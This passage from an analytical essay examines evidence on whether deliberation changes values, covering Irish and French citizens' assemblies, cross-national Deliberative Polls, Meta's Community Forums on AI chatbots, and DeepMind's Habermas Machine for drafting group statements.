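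Many of them nevertheless approved the report as a whole. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La convention citoyenne donne son feu vert à l'ouverture du chantier* reports that 92 per cent of members approved it. If the same people took part in both votes, at most 8 per cent withheld approval, so at least 15 per cent of members, or roughly two thirds of the opponents, opposed assisted dying but approved the report. The report printed their objections in full, so approving it was easier than endorsing the policy. Their approval is still good evidence that people can accept a procedure and its result while keeping the values that made them vote against that result.

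Some opponents of assisted dying still helped to choose what form it should take. On the main question, 23 per cent rejected it, but only 18 per cent chose "I am opposed" when asked about its form. The difference is about nine people, most of whom presumably picked the form they considered least bad.

There are fainter signs of the same thing in Ireland. The Convention asked its members whether, if marriage law changed, parliament should pass laws on parentage and the upbringing of children. Support was 81 per cent, slightly higher than for same-sex marriage, so at least one or two members who had not voted for the change wanted the law to deal properly with its consequences. At the end of the abortion assembly, Laffoy, the chair, told members whose views had not prevailed that she would "have regard to them", according to The University Times' *Citizens Assembly Overwhelming Endorses Dramatic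 Increase in Abortion Access* (2017). She took the minority seriously, but her promise doesn't show whether they accepted the outcome.

A law can be easier for opponents to accept if it doesn't require them to take part. The French convention voted for a conscience clause for medical staff. La Gazette France's *Aide à mourir* reports that the Constitutional Council has since interpreted the clause broadly. Pharmacists may refuse to prepare the drug, and an institution such as a Catholic hospital may refuse to take part if patients have an alternative nearby.

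Opponents outside the convention were less accepting. The Fondation Jérôme Lejeune, which campaigns against assisted dying, said it was "indignant" at the Council's decision. Politicians had referred the law to the Council five times, including one referral by the prime minister. In the National Assembly, 55 per cent of those who voted for or against the law supported it, compared with 76 per cent of the convention. The comparison is loose because politicians answer to parties and voters, but months of respectful discussion among 184 people clearly did not settle the argument for people outside the convention.

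### What a matching referendum shows

Supporters of citizens' assemblies often point out that Irish voters later approved the assemblies' recommendations. This matters to a government that wants to know whether a reform can pass, but it is weaker evidence about deliberation than it seems.

An assembly's vote can match a later referendum simply because its members were a good sample of the public. If 66 per cent of a country already favours a reform and a polling company asks 99 randomly chosen people to vote without any discussion, about 66 of them will vote yes, give or take nine or so by chance. If deliberation had changed many minds in one direction, the assembly's vote should have differed noticeably from that of a public that had not deliberated. A close match is therefore slight evidence against a large effect of deliberation, although the referendum campaign may have changed voters'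 minds in the same way, or voters may have followed the assembly's lead.

The Irish assemblies' votes do not consistently match the referendum results. On same-sex marriage, the Convention was 17 percentage points more favourable than voters were two years later, a larger gap than chance would normally produce in a random sample of that size. Deliberation could explain the gap, but so could the presence of 33 politicians among the Convention's members or the effect of the no campaign on voters.

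On abortion, how closely the assembly matched the referendum depends on which assembly ballot is compared. The 66 per cent referendum result is close to the assembly's vote for abortion on request, but far below the 87 per cent who opposed keeping the Eighth Amendment in full. It is also well above the 57 per cent who wanted to leave the matter to parliament, the proposal closest to the one in the referendum.

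Irish opinion was probably changing anyway. One argument for same-sex marriage at the Convention was that the constitution should reflect how public opinion had evolved, so some members thought the change had already happened. On abortion, about two thirds of voters approved the Eighth Amendment in 1983, and about two thirds voted to replace it in 2018. The assembly met for only five weekends near the end of those 35 years. It may have shown politicians that a referendum was winnable, and helped them word the question, without having much effect on what people valued.

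### Whether assemblies lean liberal

All three forums recommended the more liberal option, as did smaller citizens' juries on assisted dying in Jersey in 2021 and in England in 2024. If people who deliberate about moral questions always end up on one side, this might be because reflection favours that side or because the organisers favour it.

Critics of the abortion assembly objected to its speakers. SPUC pointed to two, one from an organisation that provides abortions in Britain and one from the Guttmacher Institute, a research body that supports abortion rights. At the Convention on same-sex marriage, the two sides had half an hour each, and the opponents included a Catholic bishop. But Sheehan was the only expert on child development, so the members who worried most about children heard only one expert's reading of the evidence. He relied heavily on one review of the research, whose author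 had written or co-written 16 of the 150 studies it covered.

Sheehan told the members about the reviewer's own studies and quoted a more sceptical Irish High Court judgment. The *Third Report of the Constitutional Convention* (Houses of the Oireachtas, 2013) records that members also received 1,077 submissions from the public and interest groups, with arguments on both sides. The French convention heard from Catholic, Muslim, Jewish, Protestant and Orthodox leaders, and from many palliative care workers. Since the French opponents say that testimony from carers helped to persuade some of them, the speakers there cannot all have favoured the same side.

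Members also had some control over the questions. The Citizens' Assembly's *Fifth Meeting of the Citizens’ Assembly on the Eighth Amendment* (2017) describes how they agreed on the issues and the exact wording before voting on abortion, and The University Times reports that their amendments delayed the vote. The ballot was secret, and 88 members voted, according to Hot Press' *Citizens Assembly delivers verdict on 8th*. Abortion on request would still have had a majority if every absent member had voted against it.

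The choice of topic may matter more than the choice of speakers. A government satisfied with a law has little reason to hold an assembly on it. Macron had promised a national debate on the end of life in 2022, when reform was already on the agenda. Assemblies therefore tend to consider questions on which opinion has begun to shift, and in Western Europe opinion on these subjects has mostly become more liberal. Volunteers may also be more open to change than people who decline. Gastil and colleagues found that deliberation does not seem to push people to the left in general. An assembly in a country where most people opposed the reform, with members surveyed on arrival, would be a much better test than another in a country where most already supported it.

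A permissive law also has an advantage in a divided group, because people can vote for it without sharing the values of those who will use it. Someone who would never ask for an assisted death may still think the state should not prevent others from doing so. She agrees with them about what the law may forbid, but may still disagree about how a person ought to die. The French supporters made this point by arguing that the option forces nobody to take it. Their opponents replied that once the option exists, every patient and family will have to consider it, and some patients will feel they are a burden for choosing to live.

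## Deliberation across countries and worldwide

Within each of the Irish and French assemblies, members had mostly lived under the same laws and followed the same news. If reflection brings people in general together, it should also narrow the differences between countries. Opinion can move the same way everywhere without narrowing them. Suppose 40 per cent of people in one country and 60 per cent in another support a carbon tax, and a weekend of discussion raises support by ten points in both. Support would have grown in both countries, but they would still be 20 points apart.

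If the gap does narrow, the explanation depends on whether people from the two countries talked to each other. In mixed groups, they may have persuaded one another, or may only have been polite to foreigners. If each country held its own discussion, neither persuasion by foreigners nor pressure to agree with them can explain the change. Separate groups that reach the same conclusion are therefore in one way better evidence of where reflection leads. That evidence is weaker if both groups read the same briefing document, because the document may have led them to the same conclusion.

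| Forum | Participants | Control group | Who talked to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's Europe, 2007 | 362 from 27 EU states | None re-interviewed | People from different countries |
| EuroPolis, 2009 | 348 from 27 EU states | 722 | People from different countries |
| Global Assembly, 2021 | 100 from around the world | None | People from different countries |
| Meta Community Forum, 2023 | 1,545 from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | 1,108 | Compatriots only |
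| Meta Community Forum, 2024 | Nearly 900 from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | 1,033 | Compatriots only |

### Old and new members of the European Union

Tomorrow's Europe was the first Deliberative Poll to cross national borders. *Considered Opinions on Further EU Enlargement* (Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues, 2009) reports that a polling company interviewed 3,550 people across the European Union, 362 of whom spent a weekend at the European Parliament building in Brussels. With the help of interpreters working between 23 languages, they discussed pensions, economic competitiveness, Europe's role in the world and whether the EU should admit more countries.

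Most countries sent too few people to analyse separately (Luxembourg sent two). Luskin and colleagues therefore compared the 105 participants from the 12 states that had joined since 2004 with the 257 from the 15 older members. The table gives average support for enlargement on a scale from 0 to 1, at the first interview, on arrival in Brussels and at the end.

| Support for admitting | Newer members | Older members | Gap |
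|---|---|---|---|
| Any country that meets the conditions | 0.78, 0.69, 0.61 | 0.62, 0.58, 0.60 | 0.15, 0.11, 0.01 |
| Turkey | 0.58, 0.58, 0.49 | 0.55, 0.54, 0.50 | 0.03, 0.04, −0.01 |
| Ukraine | 0.78, 0.60, 0.54 | 0.65, 0.59, 0.60 | 0.13, 0.01, −0.06 |

The two groups of countries did converge in their views on enlargement in general, almost entirely because participants from the newer members became less supportive of it. *Considered Opinions on Further EU Enlargement*, a summary from the Open Society Foundations, which helped fund the poll, also reports that the two groups "tended to converge". Fishkin made much the same claim in an article on openDemocracy.

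On Ukraine, the gap had closed before participants arrived in Brussels, so people from other countries cannot have closed it by persuasion. By then, those who had accepted the invitation had been following the news and talking to their families. On the general question, most of the narrowing happened during the weekend. The first figures are not strictly comparable with the later ones, because most people gave their first answers by telephone and the rest on paper. No control group was interviewed at the end, so it is hard to rule out the effect of events in the news.

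The reasons for the change seem to have been largely practical. Participants commented on the pace of enlargement 19 times in the discussions, each time to say that it was too fast. Luskin and colleagues suggest that participants from newer member states realised their countries might have to share EU money with the next entrants. If so, they reached the same opinion as participants from older member states partly by working out their own countries' interests.

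This poll also asked about values more directly than most. Participants rated the importance of eight things, including economic growth, autonomy, tradition and helping people in other parts of the world. None of these ratings clearly predicted participants' final views on enlargement in general after the researchers controlled for beliefs about its effects. The best predictor was the belief that adding countries would help the economy. Values mattered more for views on Turkey. Participants who came to care more about helping people elsewhere also became more favourable to its membership. Luskin and colleagues compared participants from newer and older member states on their policy opinions and knowledge but not on these ratings, so they found convergence on a policy but did not test for convergence in values.

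Aldrin and Hubé (2011), in *Devenir les ambassadeurs de l'Europe* ("Becoming Europe's ambassadors"), argue that the event was a political instrument that displayed a pro-European mixing of cultures. A weekend in the European Parliament may well have encouraged people to think like Europeans, but it did not make them want the larger Union that many of the EU's supporters would have preferred.

### EuroPolis

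EuroPolis took place just before the European elections of June 2009. In *Europolis and the European public sphere* (2014), Fishkin, Luskin and Siu report that the organisers randomly assigned participants to 25 small groups, with a limit on the number of languages in each, and provided simultaneous interpretation. They interviewed participants and controls again after the election. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean a more welcoming attitude to immigrants or more support for action on climate change.

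| Average score | First interview | End of event | After the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, participants | 0.583 | 0.618 | 0.602 |
| Immigration, controls | 0.545 | not asked | 0.539 |
| Climate, participants | 0.668 | 0.747 | 0.719 |
| Climate, controls | 0.650 | not asked | 0.667 |

By the last interview, participants had moved 0.025 further than controls on immigration and 0.034 further on climate. These effects are small, but over half of the change during the event remained some weeks later.

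Some of the questions came close to values. The immigration score included whether immigrants from outside the EU needed to be Christian, white or committed to the national way of life, which is partly a question about who may belong. It also included policy questions about border controls and penalties for employers. The climate score combined a question about whether climate change was a serious problem with one about whether to fight it even at the economy's expense. New beliefs about how serious the problem is could change both answers.

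Fishkin and colleagues give Europe-wide averages, which cannot show whether the countries converged. National differences were large. The Italian newspaper Il Messaggero reported that 92 per cent of the Italian participants were worried about immigration, against a European average of 39 per cent. The overall rise would look the same whether the Italians had moved towards everyone else or every country had moved by the same amount.

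According to the *Final Report Summary* published by the European Commission on CORDIS, participants also came to identify more as Europeans rather than just as citizens of their own countries. A shared identity is closer to a shared value than an opinion on border controls is. But three days in Brussels with people from 26 other countries would remind participants that they were European, and the effect may have faded once they went home.

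### A hundred people from around the world

EU countries share a parliament and much of their history, so agreement among them is weak evidence about humanity. The Global Assembly of 2021 recruited members from around the world. According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, the organisers chose 100 points on the globe by a lottery weighted by population density, using a NASA database. They then worked with community organisations near each point to recruit candidates, and held a second lottery to select the 100 members. UNA-UK, which promotes the work of the United Nations in Britain, reports that 60 per cent of the members came from Asia and 17 per cent from Africa, half were women, and 70 per cent earned 10 dollars a day or less.

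The members met online for 68 hours between 7 October and 18 December 2021. Global Assembly's guide for facilitators records that 98 of them finished. They wrote a People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth in time for COP26, the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow. Bürgerrat's *Global Assembly demands climate action* dates the declaration's publication to 1 November, less than four weeks after the first session.

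It is impressive that people with such different lives could agree on a text. But as with the citizens' assemblies, members can approve a text for many reasons, and there was no control group to show how much their views would have changed anyway while the conference was in the news. With 100 members for the whole world, most countries had one representative or none, so no questionnaire could have measured the gaps between countries.

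The question also assumed that there was a crisis. It asked how humanity could "address the climate and ecological crisis in a fair and effective way", yet UNA-UK reports that 32 per cent of members did not think climate change was a crisis. Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process* states that one committee chose this wording and wrote the information booklet. The word "fair" can also hide disagreement, as "solidarity" did in the French convention. One member might want every country to cut its emissions by the same proportion, while another might want the countries that grew rich on coal to make most of the cuts.

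### Separate discussions about AI

Meta has run a series of Community Forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The first, in 2022, dealt with harassment in shared virtual spaces (the metaverse). The second, in October 2023, asked how AI chatbots should behave. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that 336 Brazilians, 402 Germans, 414 Spaniards and 393 Americans took part online over a weekend, in video groups with an automated moderator. Participants talked only with people from their own country, in what the researchers call "four independent deliberations". The event can therefore show whether separate groups moved in the same direction or reached similar answers, but not whether people persuaded each other across borders.

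The table shows the percentage of participants who agreed with each of four statements before and after deliberation. The last column is the difference between the highest and lowest country percentages, calculated from unrounded figures.

| Statement | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact | 78, 82 | 56, 61 | 66, 75 | 50, 54 | 28, 27 |
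| Informed users may use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance | 38, 38 | 26, 37 | 30, 37 | 37, 37 | 12, 1 |
| Users may interact with chatbots in any legal way, informed or not | 65, 64 | 50, 47 | 50, 48 | 46, 42 | 19, 22 |
| Chatbots should draw on the user's national organisations, whatever their human rights record | 54, 44 | 28, 30 | 35, 34 | 35, 39 | 25, 14 |

As in the hypothetical carbon tax example, approval of AI's impact rose in every country and the gap between countries hardly changed. On romance, the four countries ended up almost level, but German opposition stayed at about 50 per cent. Support grew in Germany mainly because fewer people answered "don't know" or put themselves in the middle. German participants had also started 1.1 points below the German control group on a 0-to-10 scale, so they may have been untypical.

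The statement about legal uses concerns much the same freedom, but the gap on it grew slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. If people in the four countries had come to share a view about personal freedom, their answers to both statements should have become more similar. The human rights statement is the best candidate for convergence on something like a value. The gap on that statement nearly halved, mostly because support fell in Brazil, though it remained higher there than in the other three countries.

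The report's main tables give each country's average rating for 26 proposals on the same 10-point scale. Between the first survey and the last, the gap between the highest and lowest country narrowed on 17 proposals and widened on nine. The average gap fell from 1.05 points to 0.97, so the countries finished nearly as far apart as they began. Compared with the control group, participants' opinions changed significantly on only seven of the 36 proposals in Brazil, eight in Germany and 11 in Spain.

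Before the discussions, between 46 and 53 per cent of participants in each country favoured making chatbots as humanlike as possible if the user knew it was a chatbot, but only 17 to 27 per cent favoured it if the user did not. This difference had grown by the end. People in all four countries seem to care about not being deceived, but a study that measures only convergence would miss this agreement because it existed before the discussions.

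Most of the other proposals touched only lightly on values. Meta explains in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that it wanted public feedback to supplement expert advice. That is a sensible reason to ask how often a chatbot should remind users that it is a machine, but the answers are little evidence of what Germans and Brazilians think they owe their parents, or whether they put liberty before equality.

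Later forums have reached countries with less in common. The 2024 forum covered AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), it again consisted of independent national deliberations, this time in five countries. In November 2025 the lab held a forum on the same subject with several companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, a page updated in March 2026, reports that 503 people from India and the United States considered how people should use AI agents and where the agents are most valuable. Indians and Americans could agree completely on these questions and still disagree about religion, family or the role of the state.

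### Shared briefings, translation and missing people

In the 2023 forum, one advisory committee vetted the briefing materials for all four countries. This makes the national results comparable, but the shared selection of arguments may have shifted opinion in the same direction in every country. A better test would have a separate team in each country write its own materials. If opinions still converged, the briefing would be a much less likely explanation.

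Translation can distort the measured gap between countries as well as the conversation. If the word for "offensive" sounds harsher in German than in Spanish, Germans will seem less tolerant of offensive chatbots than Spaniards even if both hold the same view. If the wording stays the same, the translation adds the same amount to the gap before and after deliberation, and a study could find a lasting disagreement where none exists. But if participants learn during the event what the organisers mean by the word, the gap will shrink even though nobody's opinion has changed.

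The forums also leave out many of the people who would make the test hardest. Meta's 2023 participants came from online panels that people choose to join, and only 9.4 per cent of those interviewed took part. The researchers weighted the results by age, sex and education, but giving more weight to older Brazilians who are online does not show what those without an internet connection think. The Global Assembly did more to include such people by paying its members and providing translation and technical support, as e-mc2.gr's *Global citizens' assembly to be chosen for UN climate talks* describes. The European events were held in person, so participants had to travel to Brussels. At Tomorrow's Europe, 46 per cent of participants had a university degree, compared with 27 per cent of those interviewed who did not attend. Graduates willing to spend a weekend abroad may already have more in common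 with one another than their neighbours do, which would make the countries look more alike than they are, even before the discussion begins.

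## Group statements written by AI

Members of the Global Assembly had to agree on a declaration that people from very different countries could all approve. A language model, an AI system that generates text, can now draft such a document in seconds and fit it to the opinions of the people who will vote on it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), mostly researchers at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, tested such a system on British adults in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They found that participants liked its statements and groups were less divided afterwards.

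They called the system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In their summary, he proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Their results seem to support that idea, although people can approve a text without agreeing on the question that divided them.

### From five opinions to one statement

In a typical session, five people spent about an hour on three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to one another. After rating their own position on each question, they went through these steps for each one:

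1. Each member had five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model received all the opinions and generated 16 candidate group statements.
3. A smaller model, called a reward model, predicted how each member would rank the candidates, given what that member had written.
4. The system combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner, as in an election. It repeated the process to produce several winning statements.
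5. The members rated and ranked these statements themselves, and a real election under the same rule chose one.
6. Each member wrote a private critique of the chosen statement. The system used the critiques to produce revised statements, and the members voted again.
7. The members chose between the original winner and the revised one.

After all three questions, they rated their own positions again.

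The reward model learned from the rankings of earlier participants. It gives each statement a score for each member, and the gap between two scores determines how likely that member is to prefer one statement to the other. If the scores are *r₁* and *r₂*, the predicted chance that the member prefers the first statement is

*1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))*

Equal scores give a chance of 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent.

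The system had a forerunner, which Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) describe in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. It had no critiques, and it combined predicted levels of agreement instead of rankings. If *uᵢ* is the predicted agreement of member *i* in a group of *n*, the value of a statement to the group is

*W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))*

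where *α* sets how much the rule favours the least satisfied members. At *α* = 0, *W* is the average. As *α* grows, *W* approaches the agreement of the unhappiest member. Suppose four members would rate one statement 6, 6, 6 and 2 out of 7, and another 5, 4, 5 and 4. The average favours the first statement, by 5 to 4.5, while the rule that looks only at the unhappiest member favours the second, by 4 to 2. In practice the choice of rule made no reliable difference to how much members agreed with the statements.

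Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that adding up levels of agreement is flawed because it assumes that one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's, and may reward people who exaggerate. The Habermas Machine therefore uses only the order in which each member would rank the statements, and combines these rankings using the Schulze method.

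Suppose seven people rank statements A, B and C. Three rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by five votes to two, B beats C by five to two, and C beats A by four to three, which makes a majority cycle like the earlier one over power plants. The Schulze method breaks the cycle by also counting indirect wins, each of which is only as strong as the weakest win in its chain. C beats A directly with four votes, but A beats C indirectly with five, because A beats B and B beats C with five votes each. A therefore ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because A's direct win has five votes and B's only chain to A includes C's four-vote win, so A is the overall winner.

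The method also stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote. This is useful when a language model writes all the candidates, because several may be versions of the same idea.

### AI and human mediators

To compare the AI with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. The mediators received training in writing group statements and a generous bonus each time the group preferred theirs. The experiment had no critique stage. The groups preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time.

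The AI's lead over amateurs is modest. Its statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but group members still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers adjusted for length. A set of 155 raters from outside the groups found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view.

The evidence on fairness is more mixed than the article's summary suggests. According to the summary, outside judges rated the AI higher on perceived fairness, among other qualities. In the detailed results, the judges thought the AI's statements were less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, but saw no clear difference in whether the statements summarised the group's opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

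The critiques seem to have helped. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64 to 68 per cent of final choices. People might prefer a revision simply because they have worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment. All 245 participants wrote critiques, but some of the new statements were written without using them. Participants ranked the statements that used their critiques higher.

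These experiments took place in 2023 and used old models, both versions of Chinchilla, which DeepMind introduced in 2022. The researchers' own model outperformed a newer and larger one, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was given instructions but no special training. They expected a larger model with the same training as theirs to do better still. Their 2026 paper reports no new trial of the machine, but it cites early evidence that a similar tool can improve Community Notes, the corrections that users of the social network X attach to misleading posts. A current system might beat human mediators by more than 56 to 44, but it would still be unclear what people mean when they endorse its statements.

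### Whether members changed their positions

Members rated a plain position, such as "Taxes are too high", before and after the session. The researchers subtracted the percentage of the group on one side from the percentage on the other. A group split three to two scores 20, a group split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

In the three main experiments, with 1,692 participants in total, the average score rose by 6 to 9 points. When one person joins the majority in a group split three to two, that group's score rises by 40 points, so the average would rise by 8 points if this happened in one group in five and nothing else changed. In the first experiment, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. The score does not measure how strongly people feel, so it stays the same when someone moves from strong to mild disagreement, even though that person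 is now closer to the others.

Members might have moved closer together just because they learned what the others thought. To check this, the researchers had 372 people read and rate one another's opinions without any group statement. Their agreement did not change, a statistically significant difference from the main experiments. This is one of the better controls in research on deliberation, because it separates the effect of seeing other people's arguments from the effect of the statement a mediator writes from them.

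But members can also see where the group stands from a statement that begins "We believe", more plainly than from a set of separate opinions. Some may have changed their views to fit in, as people did when Teger and Pruitt let them learn one another's positions without discussion. Tessler and colleagues found that groups did not move further towards the majority when more of the statements they saw leaned that way, which is evidence against simple repetition as the cause of the shift. In surveys after the sessions, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

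The convergence may not have depended on the AI either. In an exploratory analysis, groups also converged in the rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement. Any text that most of the group likes may have a similar effect.

### Majorities and minorities

A system that aims for broad approval could write only what most of the group thinks. To test whether this one did, the researchers used software that turns a text into 768 numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they drew a line between the numbers for a plain "yes" and those for a plain "no", then calculated where each opinion and group statement fell on it.

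On average, the minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement. After the critiques, that weight rose to 0.36. If the majority's opinions were all at 1 on the line and the minority's all at 0, the first statement would be at 0.71 and the revised one at 0.64. The minority probably had more to object to in the first statement, so its critiques had more effect on the revised one.

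People who disagreed with most of their group got a statement more favourable to their view, but some of them gave that view up. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. These figures are consistent with either a fair exchange or gentle pressure on the minority.

The measure is also fairly rough. A text's place on the line accounted for only about 41 per cent of the variation in the positions people said they held. The measure would not distinguish a statement that proposes a real compromise from one that says very little about the question, since both could land in the middle.

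### A representative sample

Most participants came from an online platform where people do paid tasks. For a final test, the Sortition Foundation, which recruits members for citizens' assemblies, found 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week for three weeks and considered nine questions, without hearing from experts. Agreement within the groups rose much as it had in the earlier tests.

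Because every group considered the same questions, the researchers could also see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
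| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is stronger for the first two than for the other three. Opinion on Brexit did not move, and opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 per cent, which could be due to chance. The assembly had no separate control group, but none of the sessions included a briefing that could have pushed everyone in one direction. The language model might have done so. Groups moved slightly more towards a position when the statements leaned towards it, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

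Not all of these shifts were convergence. On asylum, the assembly went from a clear majority against to an almost even split. If everyone who did not agree was opposed, its score on the researchers' measure of agreement would have fallen from 22 to 2. On national pride, the topic closest to a value, the score would have fallen from 16 to 14. As in the Colorado experiment, small groups can become more united while the population as a whole does not.

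### Three explanations for an agreeable statement

When a divided group endorses a statement, this is convergence only if its members have changed their views on the question. They may instead have already agreed on more than they realised, and the statement may have put this into words, or the wording may be so careful that nobody has much reason to object.

A published example shows how hard it can be to tell them apart. Bakker and colleagues asked people whether to lower speed limits. One participant wanted lower limits because fast driving pollutes, wastes fuel and kills people. The other two thought the limits were mostly fine, though one wanted to reduce some of the lower ones, such as 30 miles an hour in built-up areas. The forerunner wrote a three-sentence statement.

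| What the sentence says | Where it comes from | What it does to the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Current speed limits are appropriate | The two who thought the limits mostly fine | Settles it, against lower limits |
| Limits need stricter enforcement, especially where there are many pedestrians, as near schools | One of them mentioned enforcement and the other mentioned schools | Avoids it, since people can want enforcement whatever the limit is |
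| People need to learn more about the effects of driving too fast, such as those on fuel and pollution | The participant who wanted lower limits | Avoids it, by using that person's reasons to support a different proposal |

The first sentence rejects the change one participant wanted and omits the suggestion of lower limits in built-up areas. The other two sentences reflect part of each person's opinion, but the last one also recommends education, which nobody had asked for. The statement does not specify how much pollution or how many deaths would justify slower journeys, which is where the participants' values may differ. Bakker and colleagues picked this example at random from statements on divisive questions with three opinions. In the later system, the participant who wanted lower limits could have objected in a critique.

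The before-and-after ratings are the best evidence that some people changed their views. Participants also reported in 30 per cent of cases that their view had come closer to the group's.

Other answers suggest that many statements expressed something members already believed. In 60 per cent of cases, participants said their view had not changed. But they chose their original opinion as the best expression of their current view in only 33 per cent of cases, and the group's final statement in the rest. So in at least 27 per cent of cases, people preferred the group's words to their own without thinking they had changed their minds. The forerunner's results suggest the same. In 41 per cent of the rounds where members had started on opposite sides, at least one statement won some degree of agreement from everyone.

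Those results also fit the idea that the wording was merely hard to object to. Bakker and colleagues have evidence against the simplest version of this idea, that the system writes pleasant generalities that would suit any group. They sometimes withheld a member's opinion from the system without telling anyone. Members whose opinions the system had used agreed with the statement more than those whose opinions were withheld, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but they did not rate its quality clearly higher. The statements were therefore specific to the group, though they could still be evasive. If the system had not seen the opinion of the participant who cared about pollution, it would probably have omitted the sentence about pollution, and that participant would have liked the statement less, even though the sentence did nothing to lower any speed limit.

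Outside raters found the AI's statements more informative than the human ones, which is better evidence against evasion. This isn't conclusive, because a text can be informative without addressing the disputed point. A direct test would ask people who had endorsed a statement to choose between two specific policies, both compatible with it. If they split along the same lines as before, the statement had only hidden their disagreement.

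Tessler and colleagues accept in their 2026 paper that the problem could get worse as groups grow. A system that seeks the approval of thousands of people might produce short, bland statements. They suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for everybody. People could inspect the statements at every level and see where their view had been kept or dropped. But each stage could also remove more of what some members could not accept.

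### Objections to aiming for agreement

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, the political theorist Palomo Hernández argues that the machine's design requires agreement. A group can't end by concluding that its members' positions are irreconcilable, because the machine always produces a statement and its makers judge it by how many people approve. He also thinks that naming the machine after Habermas rests on a misreading. He says Habermas asks people to enter a discussion open to agreement, but considers actual consensus unattainable and any result open to challenge.

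He also objects that the participants never argue with one another. They write and rate statements alone, and the software does the reasoning that connects their views. In his view, deliberation should help people work out what to want, while the software takes their preferences as given and searches for the text that best satisfies them. Some participants did change their positions, which partly answers the objection. But they did so after reading a statement, and nobody had to defend a view to someone who rejected it, so this is a thin form of deliberation by Fishkin and Luskin's standard.

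Palomo Hernández also criticises the choice of questions. A language model generated them from examples the researchers had written, and the researchers then removed any that seemed likely to provoke extreme or offensive answers. This was a sensible precaution with paid strangers, but it may have excluded some of the conflicts in which people's values are furthest apart, so the results may make agreement look easier than it is.

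Other critics have more general doubts. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe (2025) accepts that AI can help people deliberate, but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, whether it includes everyone's moral outlook, and what idea of rationality it assumes. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, calls the experiments impressive and statistically sound, but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik published a commentary, *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024), in the same issue of *Science* as the original article. The New World quotes them as saying that preventing the erosion of democracy also requires attention to "political institutions, electoral rules, and the behaviour of elites". Political parties that compete over asylum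 may have good reasons to keep disagreeing about it even if five strangers really agree.

Tessler and colleagues do not answer these critics by name in their 2026 paper, but they address many of the same concerns. They say that the machine's statements are proposals for people to amend or reject, and should not be binding. They concede that private mediation does little to build trust or empathy between members, and that nobody yet knows how much this affects whether people accept the result. They also acknowledge that the machine relies on members being honest. Members might shift the revised statement in their favor by overstating their objections, and they would have more reason to try this if the outcome affected their taxes than they did in an experiment.

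On consensus, they reply that "common ground" need not mean full agreement. It can be a statement of shared values or a list of what the group agrees and disagrees about, which would be closer to meta-agreement. A machine that wrote such lists would meet much of Palomo Hernández's objection. The machine in the experiments could mention disagreements, but its training rewarded it for statements that people liked, whether or not those statements included the points on which people still differed.

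### Endorsement, values and time

The researchers' definition of common ground also limits what the experiments can show about values. They use the term for claims that people accept for the sake of a conversation, not necessarily as deep personal beliefs. In the 2024 article they add that someone may endorse a statement because the process seemed fair, much as most opponents of assisted dying in the French convention seem to have approved its final report. An endorsement therefore does not measure a person's values. The researchers did not ask about values separately, so they cannot say whether anyone's values changed.

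The researchers also did not test whether the changes lasted. Participants gave their final ratings minutes after reading the last statement, and the article reports no later survey. The virtual assembly could easily have repeated the first week's questions in the third, but each of its three meetings dealt with new ones. People using the machine spent about fifteen minutes on each question, whereas in Dallas even a whole weekend of discussion had little effect on policy opinions ten months later.

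## AI used to elicit values, prompt reflection and simulate discussion

Besides writing group statements, AI systems can ask people why they hold an opinion, prepare them for a discussion, moderate it, or simulate it without them. The systems that interview people come closest to measuring values, which most Deliberative Polls don't try to do.

### Interviewing people about what they value

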